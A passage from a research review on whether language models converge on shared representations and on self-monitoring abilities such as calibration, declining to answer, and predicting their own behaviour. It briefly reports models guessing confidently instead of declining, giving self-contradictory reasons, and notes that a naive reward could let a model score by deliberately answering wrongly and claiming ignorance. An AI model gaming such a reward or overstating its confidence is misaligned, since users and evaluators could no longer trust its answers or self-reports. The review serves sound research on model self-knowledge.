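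Neighbour overlap also depends on how researchers measure it. For the BLOOMZ family, normalising the activations differently changed the correlation between model size and overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With more images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test requires agreement on finer distinctions. But the chance level fell proportionally more, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

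In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. For each network, they linked all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared which links two networks shared. This overlap grew with model ability even after calibration, but the trend weakened as they required the link lengths to match more closely. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the neighbour test. On either account, networks' representations match better on which inputs are related than on how far apart they are.

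### How much of the agreement comes from training?

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that trained language models had less similar representations than untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if training made networks alike. The study gave 800 reasoning problems to models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and compared the 14 smaller models with untrained versions with random weights. The average CKA between two models was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also lower after training, at 0.435 compared with 0.592. Its chance level was below 0.01 in both cases, so a change in the chance level can't explain the difference.

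Usama and Chang conclude that the transformer design makes networks similar from the start and that training then drives them apart. But untrained networks might be similar only because they pass on a scrambled version of the same input, which keeps problems with similar wording close together. Training could replace this superficial similarity with a learned similarity that scores lower. Either way, a CKA of 0.6 between trained models is not by itself evidence that they learned the same things, because the similarity may have been there before training.

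Agreement between the networks also varied by layer. Usama and Chang divided the layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models were much less similar in the layers after information about their own correctness became readable.

Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). The exception was mathematics, where they were more alike on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, while questions about science or common sense allow several. This explanation is untested, but it fits the "few workable solutions" premise.

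Research on world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, suggests that a shared task can create agreement between networks. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of the same design on top of different vision networks, whose weights stayed fixed. Early in training, the predictors usually agreed with each other less than the vision networks did, but they often became more alike again with further training. They did not generally grow more similar to their own vision networks, so they hadn't simply copied the agreement between those networks.

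This happened mainly when the vision networks were transformers. A predictor based on ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed different from the rest. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture. But that predictor also performed worst on four of the five planning tasks, and Huh and colleagues would expect a weak model to differ from strong ones whatever its architecture.

A routine training choice can determine whether networks arrive at similar representations. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to compress and reconstruct data. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs at any finite dataset size met the criteria for agreement on neighbours or CKA. With the penalty, agreement became reliable once there was enough data. The task and network design were the same in both cases, so agreement was contingent on the penalty.

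### Grading the convergence

These results score unevenly on Powell and Mariscal's three measures. Specificity is fairly low, because a list of neighbours leaves out most of what a representation contains. Networks clearly share something general, like insulation in the earlier example, but it is less clear that they share anything as specific as blubber.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) makes a more specific proposal, that a network represents a thing approximately as a sum of its attributes, so that "apple" combines directions for "fruit", "red" and so on. Attributes extracted from vision and language models often matched each other better than the original activations did. Different networks may therefore use much the same attributes but weight them differently, which would also explain why a thing has similar neighbours in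 different networks but at different distances.

Language models are only partly independent of one another because they share text and architecture. Vision and language models are more independent, since they learn from different kinds of data, but their agreement is also more fragile. As Shi and colleagues added images and the neighbour test became finer, overlap fell fastest between vision and language models, more slowly between two vision models, and hardly at all between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Similarly, Ord and Summers found that reports of repeated evolution in animals became rarer as evolutionary distance grew.

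Any system that learns from broad data about the everyday world meets the main condition for convergence. Huh and colleagues don't expect convergence from specialised systems, such as one that only predicts protein structure, because shortcuts may serve a single purpose better than a general model of reality. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. So the evidence for convergence is strongest for common things that appear in every system's training data.

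### Does a self-model have a shared target?

According to the Platonic hypothesis, separately trained networks develop similar representations because representing the same outside world is useful to all of them. A network's internal states are not part of that world. For example, if one model can't recall the capital of a remote district, another model's training data don't describe that failure.

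The model of representations that Bangachev and colleagues propose makes the difference precise. Leaving out noise, it says that the representation of an input *X* is

*A* × (*Z*(*X*) ⊙ *M*).

Here *Z*(*X*) lists which attributes the input has, *M* is the weight the network gives to each one, ⊙ means multiplying them entry by entry, and *A* contains the directions the network uses for them. Only *Z* is the same for every network, because it depends on the input alone. *Z* can therefore include "this is a fruit" but not "I don't know this", which can be true of one network and false of another for the same input.

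Two accurate self-monitors should often disagree. Suppose models A and B each answer half of a set of questions correctly, and both are right on 30% of the set. Then A alone is right on 20%, and B alone on another 20%. If both could identify their own mistakes perfectly, they would give opposite verdicts on 40% of the questions. If A's confidence matched B's on every question, it could at best reflect how hard the questions are for models in general.

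*Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes a similar distinction within the activations that predict whether a model will be right. It separates a public part that any model can pick up, such as the question's topic, from a private part, such as whether the model retrieved the fact from memory. The Platonic hypothesis gives a reason to expect convergence only for the public part.

But two networks could have the same kind of self-monitor even if the two give different readings on particular questions, just as two animals looking at different scenes can both have camera eyes. Networks might develop similar self-monitors in three ways, even without a shared target.

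One way is through uncertainty. Every language model, whatever it knows, would benefit from a signal for how widely to spread its probability over possible next words.

Text about AI systems is another possible source, and this one does provide a shared target, because the training data includes descriptions of chatbots. Networks trained on the same descriptions may form similar representations of an AI assistant and use them when they describe themselves. They would then be converging on a publicly described character, as with the twelve models Blandfort and Pawar tested, whose self-descriptions fitted other models about as well as they fitted the models that produced them.

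Finally, networks of similar design face similar computing problems. For example, each has to combine facts stored in its weights with information from the prompt, and could benefit from a signal of whether it has retrieved a stored fact. Such signals could be similar across networks even if no text described them. However, if all the networks were transformers, the similarity might come from their shared design, like the sticklebacks' loss of armour.

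Matching activations would not show which of these had happened. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light, its causes alone don't determine whether it represents "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents also depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Likewise, a signal for "this name is obscure" and a signal for "I don't know this" would be active on many of the same questions. To tell them apart, researchers have to find questions where only one of them would be active, or see what the network does with the signal.

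### Do signals of confidence match across models?

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a direct test with three language models from different companies: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model answered 4,000 factual questions six times and could say "I don't know". Sadeghi and Becker counted a question as unknown to a model if none of its six answers was right. They then looked in each model's activations, before it began to answer, for a direction that separated unknown questions from the rest.

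To compare the models, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, using thousands of ordinary texts unrelated to the questions. A classifier for "unknown" transferred through this map achieved 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own classifier.

They also transferred a steering direction between models, adding it to the receiving model's activations to make it decline. Each model's own steering direction raised its rate of declining by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where its wrong answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. On the first kind of question, a direction from another model had 30% to 79% of the effect of the model's own. The models therefore seem more alike in how one can read this signal than in how one can use it to change their behaviour, although errors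 in the map may account for part of the difference.

This is the best evidence so far that a signal resembling confidence recurs across families of models, but it doesn't show that the signal is private. The sets of questions the models couldn't answer overlapped moderately (0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so a classifier that only detected obscure topics would also have transferred well. The models had also declined to answer in 68% to 92% of the unknown cases, so the direction may partly reflect a habit of declining certain kinds of question, which all three could have acquired in post-training. A sharper test would use only questions that one model can answer and the other can't. If a classifier from model A, applied to B's activations, correctly picked out what B knows, the shared signal would track each model's own knowledge and not just the difficulty of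 the topic.

Usama and Chang's results are less encouraging. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would solve a reasoning problem, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed this information from the activations, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed, so the models hardly relied on it when choosing answers.

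Even a single model often lacks one consistent signal of whether its answers are correct. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that classifiers could predict correctness on each of several sets of questions, but the directions they relied on could be almost unrelated. Classifiers trained on one set, TruthfulQA, did worse than chance on another, HaluEval, although a classifier trained on HaluEval itself was almost perfect. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) likewise found signals of a model's errors on both a trivia task and a reasoning task, but the directions were largely different for each.

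Models also differ in how well their classifiers work on new sets of questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), classifiers for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over simple guessing, while those for the Gemma and Qwen models did worse than simple guessing on average. If the directions vary this much between tasks and models, networks may share only the broad function of separating right answers from wrong ones, and carry it out in different ways.

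A more general signal may still exist alongside the task-specific ones. *Confidence Manifold* found that classifiers carried over much better when trained on several sets of questions at once in all five instruction-tuned models tested, but hardly better in the older GPT-2 base models. The GPT-2 models were smaller and had no post-training, and either difference could explain the result. *U-Space* (2026) measured uncertainty without using information about which answers were correct. On new sets of questions, this measure did about as well in two models as the best classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers, and better in a third (74.3% against 68.7%, where 50% is chance). A signal of uncertainty is therefore a better candidate for convergence than a signal of being right, because it depends less on the subject of the question.

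## Do language models know when they are likely to be right?

A signal of uncertainty is useful to a model only if the model acts on it. Researchers can look for the signal by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its answers with how often those answers are correct. Testing whether the model uses the signal requires giving it a decision to make, such as the option Hampton gave his monkeys to decline a memory test.

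### From letters to meanings

Much of the early evidence concerned only whether the probabilities models assigned to their answers matched their accuracy. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on such questions, and that post-training made the match worse.

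In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, so the probability a model gives that letter is also its probability for the answer. In an open question, that probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured confidence by meaning. They had a model answer each question 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its most common answer is right.

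Pretraining doesn't directly train a model to match its confidence in an answer to its chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for how this match could arise anyway. It builds on a result of Błasiok and colleagues that a network is close to calibrated when no simple adjustment of its predictions would lower its loss. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer to certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving ten percentage points from the top answer, in all its wordings, to the other answers would lower the log loss by about 0.02 per question. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can make the adjustment.

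That condition is demanding because the model writes one word at a time. To make "Paris" less likely in every wording, it has to start adjusting at the first word, so it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". It doesn't need an estimate of whether Paris is correct. The theory thus links calibration to a very simple self-model, a forecast of the model's own answer. Nakkiran and colleagues fully proved only one step of the argument, that calibration is equivalent to leaving no gains of this kind. They proved a weaker version of another step, that a model which can forecast its answers can easily adjust them. They assumed the remaining step, that pretraining finds the easy gains, taking the assumption from Błasiok and colleagues, who had proved a weaker version of it.

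The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, and that some kinds of post-training and step-by-step reasoning may destroy that calibration. More than 650 experiments tested this on trivia and maths questions, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference, even below a billion parameters.

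This is the strongest evidence of convergence for any of the five capacities so far. *P*(*C* | *K*), here the share of runs that end with calibrated answers, stays high as *K* widens to include different developers and a more than hundredfold range of model sizes. But all the runs used log loss and human text, and calibration alone doesn't determine which questions a model should decline.

### What post-training and reasoning change

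Assistants built from these base models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. To see which training step was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The base model and a version with supervised finetuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO) was much worse. The theory explains this difference, because supervised finetuning still uses log loss, which is a proper loss, and DPO does not. It implies that DPO does not train a model to stay calibrated, though DPO need not harm calibration. This is only one family of models, but calibration does seem to depend on the kind of loss.

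Base models became underconfident, however, when they reasoned through maths problems before answering. A model might reach the same answer in only 30 of 50 attempts at a school-level problem, which counts as 60% confidence, but such answers were almost always right. A model can't predict an answer at the first word of its response if it has yet to work that answer out. To check this explanation, the team trained small add-ons for several base models to predict, before any reasoning, which answers the model would give and how often. The models that could learn this more accurately were also better calibrated.

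Today's leading assistants have been through post-training and usually reason before answering, so the theory no longer covers them. Their confidence may still be useful for deciding which questions to decline. Suppose a base model is 80% confident on one group of questions and 20% confident on another, and is right that often on each. After post-training, its confidence rises to 99% and 90%, but its accuracy stays the same. It is now badly overconfident, but declining whenever confidence is below 95% would separate the two groups as well as before. In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration from *sensitivity*, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Deciding what to decline depends mostly on sensitivity.

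A model's stated confidence can also leave out information that the model has. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and rate themselves from 1 to 10 on several scales. Confidence ratings were too optimistic, and ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better. On the harder tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by about 7 percentage points for proprietary models and 9 for open ones, on a measure where 50% is chance. Effort was most informative for reasoning, while ability and confidence were better for recall. The researchers take no position on whether these ratings reflect self-monitoring. A model could rate its effort by judging how hard the task seems, which anyone else could also do.

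### Answer or delegate?

Another problem with ratings is that models can imitate how people talk about their confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided ratings by adapting animal tests into two games in which a model has to act on what it knows.

In the Delegate Game, the model gets a series of hard questions. It can answer each one itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. Before the game, the model sees how the teammate did on 50 earlier questions. The teammate is simulated, so Ackerman can set how accurate it is.

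To see how much self-monitoring could help here, suppose that the model would get half of the questions right and that the teammate has a 50% chance on each one. If the model delegates at random, the team will average 50%, however often the model delegates. If the model could predict exactly which questions it would get wrong, it could delegate only those, and the team would average 75%.

Ackerman tested 17 models from six companies, released between early 2024 and August 2025. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models first answered every question outside the game. Ackerman then checked whether, during the game, they delegated the ones they had got wrong.

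A model could do this fairly well just by delegating whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's topic, its length, its share of non-letter characters and, where available, people's ratings of its difficulty. For models whose developers provide answer probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This control is particularly useful because it helps to separate a model's judgment that a question is hard in general from its judgment that it can't answer the question itself.

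After these controls, many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the effect was small. The highest partial correlation (the correlation that remains after accounting for the controls) was 0.3, which explains about 9% of the remaining variation. Few models showed an effect on all four sets.

The correlation may be weak partly because the models' confidence is inaccurate. A model that is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to delegate, however well it monitors itself. Ackerman therefore also compared delegation with the entropy of the model's original answer, which is low if one option gets nearly all the probability and high if several options share it. This measures how well a model uses its confidence signal, whether or not the signal is accurate. The correlation rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. The probabilities were only a moderate guide to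 correctness. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the right one had the higher probability between 50% and 75% of the time, depending on the model.

The games therefore show that the signal is often poor and that models only partly use it when deciding whether to answer. When models chose to answer, almost 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given before, so the signal probably shifted with the context too. Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they did better than average on such questions.

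Newer models generally did better. On the measure based on correctness, the trend was significant for three of the four question sets and just short of significant for the fourth. But ability wasn't the only influence. GPT-5 did poorly, which Ackerman thinks may be because it was so reluctant to delegate. Nearly all of OpenAI's models leaned towards answering, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Claude Opus 4.1 also did poorly, and the reasons it gave, unprompted, for its decisions often contradicted one another. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model whose team did better than either member working alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on the short-answer or multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

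The gain in science came on the multiple-choice version. In most other cases, the team did clearly worse than its better member would have done alone.

Such differences between models of similar ability suggest that post-training matters. Ackerman argues that it can't be the whole explanation, since models from several companies succeeded, even on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have trained them to judge. But the study tested only finished assistants, with no base models for comparison, so its results can't show at which stage of training the ability arose.

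### Avoiding one's own answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what it would answer. This differs from being confident that it knows the answer, since a person can be sure they know a name but be unable to recall it. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It is told, sometimes falsely, that this answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. To do so reliably, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

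Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The score is

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate).

A model that changes 30% of its answers in the neutral version and 65% in the game scores 0.35 / 0.70, or 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, and most scored less. Picking one of four options at random would have changed 75% of the answers, and all the models changed far fewer than that.

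A model could also change more answers without any self-knowledge, by choosing at random, choosing something implausible or making its choice noisier. Ackerman tested these explanations on 12 versions of models that return probabilities. Random choice didn't fit, because the models that changed more answers did better than chance on questions they had first got wrong. Most models that changed an answer moved to the option they had ranked second, which doesn't fit a preference for implausible options. But several models' choices did become noisier, and only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 passed every test on both multiple-choice sets.

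All three come from OpenAI, so they are closer to one independent origin than to three, and Ackerman suspects that the company's post-training is the cause. OpenAI's models did not stand out in the same way in the Delegate Game, which supports treating confidence and self-prediction as separate capacities. A model could also succeed without introspection in the strong sense, by simulating its usual answer, as Binder's models may have done.

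### Training models to know what they know

If ordinary training produces only a weak ability, direct training might produce a stronger one. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and separately asked whether they knew the answers. Their measure of self-knowledge is

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate).

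The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claims to know the answer, and the false alarm rate is the same share for questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. A score of 0 means the model's claims are uninformative, and a score of about 1 is moderate.

Counting how often the claims match the results can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results on 91% of the questions, the best figure of any model tested. But it got 93% of the questions right, so it would have scored 93% by claiming to know every answer. The published figures imply that it claimed to know about 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a *d*′ of only 0.68.

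*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and 36 people, and found most of the models markedly weaker in metacognition and self-awareness. Part of this comparison has a similar problem. One of the self-awareness scores is the share of questions on which a model's claim about whether it knows the answer matches whether it answers correctly, so on hard enough questions a model could score well by always claiming ignorance.

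Park and colleagues trained five small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families using a simple form of artificial evolution. They made many copies of a model with slightly different weights, scored each copy, and moved the model's weights towards those of the best copies. A copy earned two points for a right answer it claimed to know, none for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and one for any answer, right or wrong, it claimed not to know. If they had rewarded only the match between claims and results, a model could have succeeded by deliberately answering wrongly and saying it didn't know.

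Before training, the five models scored between 0.04 and 0.64. Afterwards they scored between 0.89 and 1.02, about as high as the best proprietary models in the study. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, originally claimed to know about 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were about 71% and 31%. That model also became much better at trivia, but the smallest Qwen model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell slightly, so better answers can't explain the gain.

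The improvement carried over to other sets of questions and to languages other than English. In the most informative test of transfer, Park and colleagues first taught a model some fictional facts, then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia only. The model became better at telling which of the fictional facts it had learned. It could not have picked this up from human writing about which topics are obscure, because nobody had written about these facts. This suggests that the training improved the model's access to something about its own knowledge, and did not merely teach it which trivia questions are hard.

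Before this training, the original Qwen models already gave "yes, I know" a somewhat higher probability when they were going to be right, even where their actual yes-or-no replies were nearly uninformative. The training may therefore have strengthened a weak signal and connected it to the reply. In the original models, *d*′ also rose with size, from 0.20 to 0.29 to 0.64, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

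These experiments resemble Scott Minnich's, in which direct selection quickly produced bacteria that could use citrate. Three families of models reached much the same level of self-knowledge once researchers rewarded it, so the ability seems easy to develop from different starting points. But ordinary training had left most of the models far below that level, so how far a model develops the ability depends on what developers reward.

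### How often do strong models guess?

Finished models from different companies show how much those choices can vary. Artificial Analysis reports a guessing rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the autumn 2026 figures for OpenAI's models, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives those for Claude Opus 5.5.

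| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. "High" is the top setting for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so the label doesn't mean that Google's model was run below its maximum. But two companies' top settings may involve different amounts of reasoning, which could explain some of the spread.

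General ability can't explain the spread. At their top settings, Carbon scores 60 on the company's overall ability index and Opus 5.5 scores 59, yet Opus guesses more than four times as often. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than both and guesses the most.

A low guessing rate can have a cost, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, makes it possible to estimate this cost. If *g* is the guessing rate, the share of right answers is

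(net score + *g*) / (1 + *g*).

Judging from its net score of 54, Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Opus, with a net score of 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong. For every 100 questions, Opus attempted about 19 more than Carbon and got six or seven more right and about 13 more wrong. If the two models know roughly the same amount, Opus had about a one-in-three chance of being right on the questions that only it attempted. Declining them was the better choice on a test where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains.

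That doesn't show that Carbon has the better signal. Imagine a model that can tell apart three groups of questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of the 50 questions in the first group, a 50% chance on the 20 in the second and a 10% chance on the 30 in the third. If it answers only the first group, its guessing rate is about 5%. If it answers the first two groups, the rate is about 29%, and if it answers everything, the rate is 100%. The signal is the same in all three cases, and only the threshold for answering differs. Different thresholds could in principle account for the whole range from Argon to Astra.

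Developers have reasons to set thresholds differently. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, arguing that benchmarks without a penalty for wrong answers encourage companies to train models that attempt every question. The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A stricter threshold alone would normally reduce the number of right answers, so GPT-6 Astra probably also had more knowledge or a better signal of which answers were right.

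The spread is therefore strong evidence that acting on confidence is contingent. If high ability were enough to make a model decline questions it can't answer, the strongest models should have similar rates, and they don't. The rates differ more between companies than within them, which suggests a cause that each company's models share, such as post-training. But data and architecture also differ between companies, and models from three companies amount to only a few independent cases.

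The guessing rates don't show whether the signal itself is contingent. Researchers could test this by adapting Hampton's comparison of chosen and forced memory tests. They would require Argon, Opus and Astra to answer every question, then compare each model's accuracy on the questions it would normally answer with its accuracy on those it would normally decline. Large gaps in all three would mean that the models share a useful signal and differ mainly in when they act on it.

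## Do models know their own behaviour better than an outsider could?

A model that declines hard-looking questions may be relying on cues that any other model could use. To test for privileged access, researchers can compare how well two models predict the behaviour of one of them. If model A predicts A's behaviour better than model B does, and B has had the same information about how A behaves, then A is probably using information about itself that B can't get. A might also predict better because it is more capable, so researchers swap the roles and check whether B predicts B's behaviour better than A does.

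### Training models to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In one task, they gave a model an unfinished sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. In others, they asked whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They always asked about a property of the answer, because a model asked for the whole answer could just answer as usual. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

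Before any extra training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then finetuned them on about 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The team also trained models on one another's behaviour, using the same number of examples, to serve as the outsiders.

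| Model to predict | Accuracy of Llama 70B | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training would probably not have helped GPT-4o predict Llama, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

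The models also learned to predict the probabilities of their answers, although their training examples gave only the single most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Its second letter is then "a" 70% of the time. On a test of this kind, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for the outsider.

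Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict themselves by simulating their responses internally. Two other results fit this explanation. First, the team finetuned GPT-4o again to respond more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour more often than its old (35.4% against 21.7%), although the new training included no self-predictions. Second, the models failed when the response was too long to work out in advance. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character.

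Models also lost their advantage in predicting themselves when Binder and colleagues tested whether they could predict if they would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 76.5% of the time. Training on self-prediction did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues therefore demonstrated a narrow skill that they had to finetune into the models.

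### Would a near-copy do just as well?

If a model predicts itself by working out what it would say, a near-copy could predict it in the same way. The copy would have no access to the original's activations, but it would usually give the same answers. So if a model predicts itself better than a very different model can, the reason may be that the other model would answer differently.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models' judgements about sentences draw on their own probabilities. They used 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random seed, and gave them no extra training. For pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", they measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than the other. They also asked each model which sentence was better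 English. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a near-copy's.

On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than they fitted those of its seed variants or other models in its family. They fitted the probabilities of unrelated models slightly worse, but that gap disappeared when Song and colleagues accounted for how similar the models' probabilities were. The results were much the same when the models had to choose the more likely next word in a text.

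However, a model can answer a question about good English from what it knows about grammar, so it has little reason to consult its own probabilities. To reduce this problem, the team included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no choice of next word was correct, and still found no self-advantage. But even there, they asked the model for the better continuation, not the one it would write itself.

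The objection applies to trained models as well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to describe what a network's parts respond to and how changes to its activations or input would affect its output. Each model explained itself better than other models could explain it, even when those models were more capable. But the other models did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining.

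A decisive experiment would repeat Binder's test with two models that differ only in their random seed. If one predicted the other's behaviour almost as well as the other predicted its own, the self-advantage would be due to the predictor's resemblance to its target. Even then, simulation would give a model usable information about itself that most outsiders lack, which is enough for self-monitoring in the functional sense.

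Sampling temperature avoids some of these difficulties because general knowledge of language doesn't reveal it. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had four models from OpenAI and Google write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Models asked to write a crazy sentence nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting. The team then showed the sentences to all four models and asked them to judge the writer's temperature. The writers' judgements were no more accurate than the outsiders', and neither group did better than chance.

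Temperature is a hard test, though, because it takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities, so no activation records it directly. A model could at best infer it, for instance from words in the sentence to which it had assigned low probability. Failing to report temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report states that the network does compute.

### Where a self-advantage shows up

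Models are rarely better than outsiders at predicting whether they will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to judge whether their own and each other's answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. When the models saw only the questions, which removes that benefit, they were about equally good at predicting either model's success.

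But two models that know mostly the same things will also fail on mostly the same questions, which hides any private information. *Masked by Consensus* therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On those questions, classifiers trained on a model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions about 5% better than classifiers trained on another model's activations. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, an advantage of that size shrinks to about 1% over the whole set and is easy to miss. This result shows that the information exists in the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

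Outsiders can predict a model's broader habits at least as well as the model itself can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own past behaviour on a set of tests and asked them to predict how they would behave next. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for predictions Claude Sonnet 4 made from the same records.

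Two studies from 2026 did find an advantage without extra training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model read an explanation of another model's answer, then predicted the other model's behaviour on related questions. Explanations written by the model being predicted helped more than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some models could have drawn on reasoning they had written before answering, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning.

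The other study, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), used four tasks, such as predicting one of the first ten words of a response or identifying which of five similar questions had produced it. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). Neither study compared a model's predictions about itself with those of a near-copy, so the predictor's resemblance to the model being predicted could explain both results.

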